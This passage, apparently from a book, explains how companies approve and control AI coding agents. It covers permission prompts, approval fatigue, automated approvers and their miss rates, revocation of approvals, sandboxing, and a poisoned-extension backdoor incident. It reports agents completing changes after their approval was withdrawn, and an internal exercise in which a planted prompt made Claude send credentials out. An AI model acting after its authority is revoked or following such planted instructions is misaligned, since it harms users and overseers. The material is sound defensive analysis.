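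## Approving an agent's individual actions

A company can choose in advance which tools an agent may use, but someone still has to decide whether a particular call goes ahead. Suppose Ana's coding agent is repairing the invoice system and needs approval to run a command. Ana clicks "approve" in a box on her screen. A month later, an auditor finds the click in the log and concludes that a person reviewed the command.

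The auditor is assuming that Ana saw what the agent was actually about to do, knew enough to judge it, and paid attention, and that her approval still applied when the command ran. The log entry would look the same if any of these assumptions were false.

Reviewing the agent's code later won't necessarily make up for approving an action carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent may run commands or read secrets without leaving a trace in a code change. Ben could read every line the agent wrote and never learn that it had opened the file containing the database password.

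### What the prompt shows and who can judge it

A permission prompt usually shows a command, which may reveal little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that worked with users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Short commands can be as hard to interpret as long ones. For example, a command that runs a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

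In July, *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that some assistants' approval dialogs misdescribed the file being changed. Three vendors fixed this, while Anthropic argued that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for that decision.

Even an accurate approval prompt is useful only to someone who understands it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every command, which was reasonable because most of its users are developers who can read commands. Anthropic didn't think this would suit Claude Cowork, whose users do general office work, so it put that agent inside a fixed boundary instead. Eva, the head of accounts, is like those users. She is the best person to decide whether to pay a supplier, but she can't tell whether a line of code will delete last month's invoices unless the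 prompt describes the effect in those terms.

Developers may overrate their own understanding too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described partial understanding or none.

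People who understand a command can still disagree about whether it is too risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. No people took part, so this is weak evidence of how much real reviewers would disagree. It does suggest that a company should write down which risks it accepts, because otherwise approval may depend on who reviews the action.

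Ana is a good check on an agent that oversteps because, unlike any other reviewer, she knows what she asked for. If she told the agent to fix a date format and it asks to delete a database table, she can see that the request doesn't fit, even if she isn't sure what the table is for. Two-thirds of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't match the task.

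### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to approve many similar requests. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of launching Claude Code, whose users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If only one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Anthropic's more telling figure is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual requests. They evidently do push back when they engage with a proposal. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they overlook.

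Many users turn off approval prompts for some or all commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An "always allow" rule turns an action approval into a tool grant, usually with a broad scope and no expiry. Of the 290 reports about agents and files, 80 involved automatic approval of this kind.

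In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third admitted becoming less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the true ones are probably worse. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

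Something similar may happen in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient overall.

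Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved during those seven months, approving more of their work was sensible. Reviewers may also have written fewer comments because they found fewer problems.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic has run a more direct test, using a command it knew testers should refuse. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

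Human testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated approver, a program that decides in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated approver's rate stayed flat.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because people missed about five in six of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Perhaps they had already learned to click through prompts in their own work, or they assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter.

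The second possibility is one of several reasons for caution. Anthropic designed the test, ran it on its own product and published the result while announcing that the automated approver would become the default. The testers weren't risking their own code, and a developer connected to her company's live database might review commands more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the approver blocked in this study, which matters because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

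People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. In another group of 44, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven overreaching ones, to the person. That group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions.

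These participants saw at most 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the requests were ones they might want to refuse. Anthropic's testers reviewed commands, and only one per session was dangerous. The 13.6% therefore shouldn't be read as a general limit on human attention. Some of Yan's cases were also matters of preference. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would consider seriously harmful.

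Reducing the number of prompts didn't help by itself. Yan had a third group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Most of the others went through because the participants approved them when asked. They may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the danger. Yan recruited part of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

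### Adding a person to the automated approver

If people and the automated approver make different mistakes, requiring both to approve might work better than relying on either alone. We can check this using figures from Anthropic, which reports that the approver blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked six that the approver allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

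| | Approver blocked | Approver allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The approver alone missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands (11.0%). Also asking a person about every action would have stopped six of those, leaving 110 missed (10.4%).

Shared errors aren't the main reason. The correlation between their misses is

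(137 × 110 − 800 × 6) / √(143 × 910 × 937 × 116) ≈ 0.09

which is close to zero. Had it been exactly zero, the formula for joint misses would give 86.4% × 11.0%, or 9.5%. Perfect independence would have improved the result by less than one percentage point, because a person who misses 86% of dangerous commands will miss most of those that the approver lets through, whatever the correlation.

When the company was choosing a second reviewer to work with agent 2, Dev was a better choice than the more accurate Carla because his errors were independent of the agent's. A checker also has to be capable, and Dev still caught 70% of faults. If a careful person caught 80% of dangerous commands, independently of the approver, the two together would miss only 2.2%.

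The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way if an automated approver screened requests before they did. Ana might well pay even less attention if she knew that a program had already cleared every request she sees.

### How the automated approver decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the design. Operations that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review and undo them. The approver judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

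The approver works in two stages. A language model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with a bias towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same evidence again and reasons before deciding. When the approver blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job.

The approver sees what the user wrote and the action the agent proposes. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision, and it doesn't see the results of earlier tool calls, where an attacker might have planted instructions. This gives it some of the independence that the second nurse lacked after hearing the first nurse's answer. However, it sometimes can't tell where the agent got a piece of information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the approver can't tell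 whether the agent looked the name up or guessed it.

The approver mainly has to decide whether the user authorised the particular action. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in the code). The agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. The approver is supposed to block such a deletion because the request was vague and the loss would be permanent.

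By August, Anthropic had designed the approver to always block some actions, even if the user requests them. The main one is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Companies can add their own prohibitions. The approver can still let a forbidden action through if it fails to recognise it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. If no user is available, as in an overnight job, Claude Code stops.

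In tests reported in March, the approver wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's wishes. With so few cases of overstepping, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

The second stage accounts for much of that 17%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Over 1,000 ordinary actions, the second stage cuts wrong blocks from 85 to four. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

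Later tests gave different miss rates. Apollo Research attacked the approver with artificial cases, and Anthropic then strengthened it. In August, Anthropic reported that the approver's miss rate on those attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%. In the study with testers, the approver missed 11% of the commands. A company can't treat any one of these figures as the approver's overall miss rate, because each applies to a different mix of dangers.

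Stricter controls can block more useful work. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (September 2026), Jing found that combining a gate outside the model with a sandbox that limits what the agent's commands can reach greatly reduced the harmful actions that went through. However, the sandbox also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

By 12 November, automated approval was the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March, it had acknowledged that automated approval is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action themselves.

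That advice is compatible with the company's report that people missed 86% of dangerous commands, if the person sees only a few requests and knows that each one matters. Turan simulated this trade-off with a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 50 requests and then becomes less reliable with each one, down to catching 20% of dangerous actions. When the system referred every action to this reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it referred only the riskiest 72% of actions, even though some dangerous actions then bypassed the reviewer. The result depends on Turan's assumed fatigue curve, and nobody has yet fitted such a curve to real people. Still, a company could reasonably let the approver handle Ana's routine commands and save Ben's attention for deployments.

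The company shouldn't count the approver as a check on Ana, because she can leave the automatic mode or type a forbidden command herself. The approver mainly protects the company from the agent's mistakes.

### When an approval stops applying

Suppose the agent has finished build 7 of the invoice system and asks to deploy it to the live servers. Ben reads the request carefully and approves it at 10:00. The agent sees his approval and starts preparing. At 10:20 Ben learns that the accounts team is in the middle of a payment run, and he withdraws the approval. At 10:30 the agent tells the deployment service to go ahead, and the service confirms that build 7 hasn't changed since Ben read it and installs it.

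Ben saw the real action, understood it and paid attention, but the deployment still went ahead against his decision. The service checked the build but not whether the approval was still in force. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses a similar deployment to argue for commit-time authorization, in which the service making a change checks the approval at the moment it makes the change.

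Four properties determine how far an approval reaches.

| Property | What it means | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binding | The approval names the build, the servers and the operation | The agent deploys build 8 on the approval for build 7 |
| Expiry | The approval lapses at a set time | The agent deploys build 7 next week |
| Single use | The first deployment uses the approval up | The agent reinstalls build 7 after the team has removed it |
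| Revocation | Ben can withdraw the approval until the change happens | The agent deploys at 10:30 |

Expiry can partly replace revocation. If Ben's approval had lasted 15 minutes, it would have lapsed at 10:15, and the deployment would have failed even if he had forgotten to withdraw it. But shorter approvals mean more requests for Ben, which makes careless approval more likely.

The service has to check the approval and make the change in a single step. If it checks at 10:19 and makes the change at 10:21, the change goes ahead even if Ben withdraws his approval at 10:20. A database can prevent this by locking the approval record until the change is complete.

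This is harder when one system stores approvals and another makes the changes. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval system issue a pass that covers one exact change, works once and expires quickly. Ben can't cancel a pass once it's issued, so his withdrawal may not take effect until the pass expires, a gap of about ten seconds for a ten-second pass. Much shorter passes can expire before the change finishes when the system is busy. In one test with sixteen simultaneous workers sharing a single program, almost no changes finished before their 0.1-second passes expired.

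A service can also wrongly allow a change by combining two approvals. Suppose Ben's approval of build 7 is still in force. Ana produces build 8, and Carla approves it but then withdraws her approval. The service checks whether a valid approval exists and finds Ben's, then checks whether anyone approved the current build and finds Carla's. Both checks pass, but no valid approval covers build 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval that meets every condition, and proved by computer that a service following this rule can't make an unauthorised change. The proof assumes that every change passes through the service, that the company has listed all the relevant conditions, and that the systems issuing approvals do not falsify them. So far this error has appeared only in cases constructed for testing.

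Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security notices about other mismatches in three real agent products, all since fixed. In 12, the product did something that the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed in the meantime. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a stricter company policy. Thirteen of the 17 notices concern the same product, so the collection is poor evidence of how common the problem is in other products.

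### Whether agents notice a withdrawal

Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models would check for themselves that they still had permission to act. The instructions for the 18 tasks allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions held. After the agent had begun, the simulated owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Each model faced 36 of these withdrawals or alterations under each of three arrangements.

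When the agent received no signal, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority 25 times and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 30 times. In some of these cases the agent could not have known it lacked authority, so those cases don't reflect on its judgement. When the service sent a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol acted without authority once and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. In the third arrangement, agents had a tool for looking up the current status. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 cases and acted without authority in two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12 and acted without authority in 22.

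Notices help, but they can arrive too late. One of the weaker models often requested the change in the same message as its preparations, before it could receive a notice. The service should therefore do the check, since it receives every request just before making the change.

Santos-Grueiro also had agents fix real software bugs and publish the results after the owner had withdrawn approval to publish to the live version. When the service checked only that the code was in order, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 published all 12 of their fixes without authority. When it also checked the approval, they published none to the live version. In 11 of the 12 cases they published to a separate test area instead, where they had permission. The instructions named this fallback, but a company can easily name one in its own instructions.

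The protected service let nothing through, but this is unsurprising because the test scored it by the same rule it enforced. Its drawbacks are more informative. The extra check took less than a millisecond, but exact binding also cancelled approvals that people might have wanted to keep. In one set-up, an approval covered a specific version of a record, and changing any field, even an irrelevant one, created a new version. When agents bundled two approved changes to the same record, they could make only the first, because it invalidated the approval for the second. Companies can avoid some of this by binding an approval only to the facts that matter, but they then have to decide which facts those are.

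### Whether the decision reaches the action

Approval can also fail in the software that carries out the person's decision. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, argue that an approval step must block the actions a person rejects and complete those the person approves. To test both, they ran each case twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection. They checked the underlying records for changes instead of relying on the agent's own report.

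Across three models and 100 cases each, no model carried out a rejected action, and together they completed 293 of the 300 approved actions. Some of the seven failures were defensible. In one, the agent stopped because a price had changed, so the customer could confirm the new one.

The surrounding software was less reliable. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to complete 336 of 672 approved actions after certain pauses, although it had kept a record of every approval. When one reply approved two cancellations, a Google framework carried out only one of them in all three tasks that tested this. Failing to carry out an approved action is safer than ignoring a rejection, but the company still loses money if that action was the cancellation of a fraudulent payment.

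Rejecting an action can also fail to stop it. Deng and colleagues examined publicly shared workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and could compare approval with rejection in 59 of them. In four, the action went ahead after the person clicked "reject". Three of these never checked which button the person pressed, and the fourth recorded the rejected item as approved. The researchers chose workflows with approval steps they could interpret, so four in 59 isn't an estimate of the failure rate across n8n as a whole.

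Withdrawing an approval in conversation didn't always work either. In a simulated bank, a user approved one transfer, then sent a message withdrawing that approval and approving another transfer. In all four such cases, the Agno framework made the first transfer before processing the message. If Ben withdraws his approval by typing "please don't deploy" to the agent, the deployment service may likewise never receive the withdrawal. He needs a control that cancels the approval in the system the service checks.

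A company can try Deng and colleagues' method on its own approval step. For example, Ben asks the agent to send a test email and rejects the action at the approval step, then asks again and approves it. He should check the recipient's inbox after each test, since the log may record both decisions correctly even if the agent sent the rejected email or failed to send the approved one.

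## Approving and controlling developer workstations

Ana reads her agent's permission prompts on the same laptop that runs the agent. An attacker's program running on that laptop may be able to open her files, change the agent's settings or use the sites where she is logged in without triggering a prompt. Approving the agent, its tools and its actions doesn't prevent this, so the company also has to approve the laptop.

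An agent that Ana starts there normally runs under her account, so it can use her files, keys and open sessions too. Zorz (2026) interviewed Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, for *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. Like NIST, Thakker would give the agent its own identity. He would also attach Ana's identity to each request it makes for her, so that the agent could do only what both it and Ana have permission to do. If Ana may change the payroll code but the agent may not, the agent's change fails even when she asks for it. This protects systems that check identities, but not the files on her laptop unless the agent also runs under a separate account there.

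### What the company approves

When the company gives Ana a laptop, it approves five things:

- the system image, meaning the operating system, its security settings and the programs that the IT team installs on every laptop;
- the programs and extensions that Ana adds later, including any MCP server that runs on the laptop;
- the agent's settings, such as which commands it may run without asking;
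- the credentials stored on the laptop, including sessions that stay logged in;
- exceptions to the rules, each with a reason, an approver and an end date.

The company can put the same image on 200 laptops, but each laptop then collects different credentials. Thakker advises against ever giving an agent a long-lived credential. One that expires in an hour is of little use to someone who steals it the next day. The company can also use a proxy, a program that adds the credential to outgoing requests so that the agent never sees it. This protection can fail if the proxy stores the credential on the same laptop or adds it to any request the agent makes. In the second case, an agent following an attacker's instructions can misuse the credential without holding it.

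### Controls and who holds them

A control over Ana's laptop is weak if Ana can switch it off herself. A company could divide the controls like this:

| Control | Who sets it | What Ana can do |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of programs | IT team | Ask for another program |
| Agent settings | Security team | Make them stricter |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | Security team | Choose which project folder the agent works in |
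| Limits on outgoing connections | Security team | Ask for a new destination |
| Access to live systems | A colleague, for each request | Ask for an hour's access and give a reason |

An allowlist blocks any program the company hasn't approved. It works well against unknown programs but less well against approved programs that run other code. If the list includes Python, as many developers' lists must, an agent can write new Python scripts and the allowlist will let them all run. Code editors raise the same problem, because extensions run inside an editor the company has already approved.

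NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, the work of a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, therefore recommends that the operating system enforce the limits. An agent's own software can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't control the further programs that the command launches. A sandbox in the operating system covers those programs too. NVIDIA's team considers three controls mandatory:

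- block connections to arbitrary internet addresses, so that an attacker can't take data out or control the machine remotely;
- block the agent from writing files outside its project folder, where some files run automatically the next time Ana opens a terminal;
- block the agent from changing any configuration file, even inside the project folder, because such files can start programs outside the sandbox.

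NVIDIA applies the last rule even if Ana clicks "approve", so she has to edit the agent's configuration file herself if she wants to change it. Anthropic learned how dangerous these files can be when outsiders reported flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. Three of them let Claude Code run an attacker's code before the user had agreed to trust anything. In the simplest case, a developer only had to start Claude Code in someone else's project to review a change. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user agrees to trust the folder.

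NVIDIA's guidance recommends, but does not require, stopping the agent from reading files outside the project. Claude Code's sandbox also allows the agent to read these files, but it limits writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. An agent in such a sandbox can read Ana's access keys but cannot send them over the network. If the company opens the network for a task, it should first make the keys inaccessible to the agent.

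For everything else, NVIDIA recommends company-wide prohibitions that no user can override, a short list of permitted operations, and a default refusal of any operation on neither list unless Ana approves it. She should have to approve each exception every time, since letting one approval cover all later uses is too loose. This could bring back approval fatigue, so the company has to make the permitted list cover enough operations that exceptions are rare.

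Access to live systems needs a second person's approval. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes a design in which nobody has permanent access to critical production systems. An employee who needs access asks a colleague to approve it for a limited period and gives a business reason. Suppose Ana needs the live database for two hours a week. If her access is permanent, anyone who takes over her laptop can use that access during all 168 hours of the week. If she has access only for those two hours, it is open about 1.2% of the time. But an attacker who stays on the laptop unnoticed can wait for her next request, and Ben, who approves it, can't tell that someone else will use the access too.

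### Two-party access to model weights

AI companies also have reason to control workstations to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic argued that two-party control should apply to every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most advanced models. It compared this to a vault that opens only for two people with two keys, and thought that even young AI labs could implement such controls.

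In October 2024, Anthropic published more detailed plans, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The plans would remove permanent high-level access to the weights. Anyone wanting temporary access would have to respond to a prompt on a hardware security device, justify the request and obtain an employee's approval. Anthropic also planned to let only approved software run on employees' computers and to restrict computers that fell behind on critical updates.

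When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls in place under its ASL-3 standard. They included two-party authorization for access to weights, program allowlists, and stricter rules for reviewing and recording changes to its systems. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the places where it keeps weights, though it called these limits preliminary. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need almost 28 hours at ten megabytes per second, which gives the company time to notice and block the transfer.

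The ASL-3 controls were meant mainly to protect against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the standard's scope. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change may have honestly described what the controls could do, but Anthropic made it in the same month that it first applied the standard. Two-party authorization still makes theft harder for a dishonest employee acting alone, but a sophisticated one might deceive the approving colleague, or obtain access for a genuine reason and then misuse it.

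Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and is organised around a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. Anthropic didn't mention insiders in its published summaries of the changes in versions 3.0 to 3.3. The 2025 exclusion therefore shows what ASL-3 covered under the old policy, but is weak evidence of which insiders Anthropic now plans for.

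Anthropic has continued to tighten its security. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the weights better. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur also reports that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

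### The October 2026 extension incident

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI agents, and developers can add an extension that runs Claude Code inside it. On 29 October 2026, an attacker put altered copies of that extension in Cursor's marketplace. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, a malicious copy was available for about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and affected at most 5,000 users.

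The altered extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the computer and sent out details such as the user's name and email address. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) adds that the extension sent the names of stored settings that appeared to hold passwords or keys, but not their values. The attacker could have used these names to decide which computers were worth returning to. All this began when the editor loaded the extension, even if the developer never used it.

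On most machines the remote access failed because a necessary step required administrator rights, which the extension didn't have. The attacker's code also contained errors. The failure was partly luck, since the access could still have worked on a Mac whose owner had already turned on remote login.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, traces the attack to Fireworks, a supplier that had exposed an access key Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy records of past coding agent sessions, a few of which still contained credentials. The attacker used those credentials to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found more there, including one that allowed changes to the marketplace's stored copies of extensions, and then replaced the copies there. Anthropic's own release was clean. So was Open VSX, the public catalogue that Cursor's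 marketplace takes its extensions from, although early reports had named it as a source.

The table shows how far different approvals and controls would probably have helped.

| Approval or control | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Approve the publisher | None, because the extension appeared under Anthropic's real listing |
| Approve a version by its number | Little, because the altered copies carried ordinary-looking version numbers |
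| Compare the file with Anthropic's original | Stops the installation |
| Wait a day after a file first appears | Stops the installation |
| Withhold administrator rights | Stops the remote access on most machines, but not the reports to the attacker |
| Block unknown outgoing connections | Stops both the remote access and the reports |
| Require a second person to approve changes to the marketplace | Stops the attack at Cursor |

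Blocking connections would have helped only if the block covered the whole editor. A sandbox around the agent's commands wouldn't have contained this extension, because it ran in the editor itself. NVIDIA recommends putting the whole editor in a sandbox, but doesn't list this among its mandatory controls.

The last row, maker-checker control, would have protected every customer at once, but only if the marketplace rejected any change that lacked the second approval, whatever credential the attacker held. Cursor hasn't said whether it had such a rule. Cursor ships its own editor from a separate system that the attacker never reached.

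An extension like this can also defeat separation of duties at the companies that install it. If Ana and Ben both receive it and the remote access works, one attacker controls both laptops and may be able to submit a change as Ana and approve it as Ben. The log would show two people with separate accounts, neither of whom controls the other. Requiring someone to touch a hardware security device for each approval makes this harder, because the attacker can't do that remotely.

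Uninstalling the extension may not have been enough, because it left other programs running. Cursor advised companies to isolate affected computers, consider rebuilding them, and use a different, trusted computer to replace every credential the affected ones could reach. In effect, an affected laptop was no longer approved, and the company had to approve it again, starting with the system image.

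### Holding back updates

A company that waited one day before installing new files would have avoided the altered extension. It would also have received every security fix a day late, while attackers could already be using the flaws those fixes address. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends a short review period for new releases, with a faster route for urgent security fixes that someone has verified.

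An example with invented figures shows why the length of the wait before installing an update matters. Suppose a company installs 500 updates a year, one update in 5,000 is malicious, and researchers or other users catch 80% of the malicious ones within a day and 95% within a week. Suppose also that 50 of the 500 updates fix security flaws, and that each day without a fix carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack through that flaw.

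| Policy | Malicious updates avoided per year | Extra attacks through unfixed flaws per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wait one day | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Wait seven days | 0.095 | 0.35 |
| Wait one day, but install security fixes at once | 0.072 | 0 |

If the two kinds of attack do equal harm, waiting a day is slightly better than not waiting, but waiting a week is much worse. The third policy gives the best result, but an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. So the person who verifies a release should look for the publisher's own security notice and compare the file with the publisher's original, instead of trusting the marketplace description.

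Waiting also works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. If every company waited a day and nobody examined new releases, they would all install the malicious one a day later. The security firm Phorion found the altered extension in October, so the delay doesn't rely entirely on other customers installing updates first. A company can also try an update on a few of its own laptops before the rest. Thoughtworks cites cases in which attackers used stolen credentials within hours, so those first laptops should hold few important credentials.

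Anthropic is instead replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. This reduces the number of outside releases that could be malicious, but Anthropic has to find and fix the flaws in more of its own code. Most companies couldn't afford to do the same.

### When isolation hides the agent

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system and files. Anthropic used one as the fixed boundary around Claude Cowork. The agent's code can access only the folders the user has chosen, and the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine.

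Companies' security teams then asked why their monitoring software couldn't see inside the virtual machine. This software watches a computer for suspicious behaviour, such as a program opening files full of passwords. The isolation that confines the agent also blocks the monitoring software, so the software detects the virtual machine as a single program and can't inspect its contents.

Anthropic lets administrators collect logs from the virtual machine, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. If an agent starts deleting a shared folder at 10:05 and the company collects logs on the hour, its security team learns of it at 11:00 at the earliest. Installing the monitoring software inside the virtual machine would restore live monitoring, but an agent or attacker who gained full control of the machine could switch the software off.

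The company can still monitor what enters and leaves the isolated environment. The shared folder is on the laptop, so the monitoring software there can detect file changes, and the company's network equipment can record outgoing connections. The systems that the agent logs in to also keep records. For an agent that reads material from strangers, I expect isolation to be worth the loss of monitoring inside the environment, because it can prevent harm that monitoring would only report. A bank that has to monitor every computer live may reasonably choose not to isolate the agent and give it less access instead.

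Isolation can also be partial. Anthropic first ran the whole Cowork agent inside the virtual machine, but any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the part that calls the model outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because they were harder to audit inside, and let administrators decide which ones to allow.

### Can a company trust work from an approved machine?

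The approval of Ana's laptop is evidence only that the laptop had the approved set-up when someone last checked it. A company might conclude more than this and accept her code more readily because it came from an approved laptop.

Laptops drift away from that set-up as people install programs, change settings and forget to remove exceptions. Suppose each laptop has a 0.5% chance per day of gaining a change that nobody approved. After 90 days, the chance that a laptop has at least one is 1 − 0.995⁹⁰, or about 36%, which is about 73 laptops in a company with 200. Daily checks find most changes sooner than quarterly ones, but only in the things they compare. A check that listed extensions by name and publisher would have missed the change to the Claude Code extension.

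Administrator rights weaken the approval further. If Ana always has them, she can turn off the sandbox, remove the monitoring software and rewrite settings that ordinary users can't change. So can any program that runs with her rights. A company that checks her laptop every morning may be relying on a report that she, or an attacker, can alter. Thoughtworks advises running developer tools without unnecessary administrator rights. If Ana needs them to install a driver, the company can grant them for an hour as an exception. Controls outside the laptop, such as the code repository's rule that Ben must approve her changes, continue to work.

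Even if a laptop is configured exactly as approved, an attacker can trick its user into running harmful instructions. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher posing as a helpful colleague emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The employee ran the prompt, which looked like routine set-up instructions but included a step telling the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

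This case involved one prompt and one employee, so it doesn't show how often people fall for such requests. Claude was a poor safeguard here because its defences are designed to detect actions the user didn't want, and the user had typed the instructions. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. It concluded that only limits on the environment would work, such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials where the agent can't read them.

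Anthropic's staff later shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the instructions might reach an agent without anyone having to persuade its user.

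## What staged rollout limits

Every reviewer can miss the same fault, as Citibank's did, so a company also needs to limit the damage from a change that everyone has approved. Suppose Ana's company has approved a new version of its agent software for its 200 laptops. In a staged rollout, the company installs it on successively larger groups of laptops and can stop between stages, which limits how many laptops a fault reaches before someone notices it.

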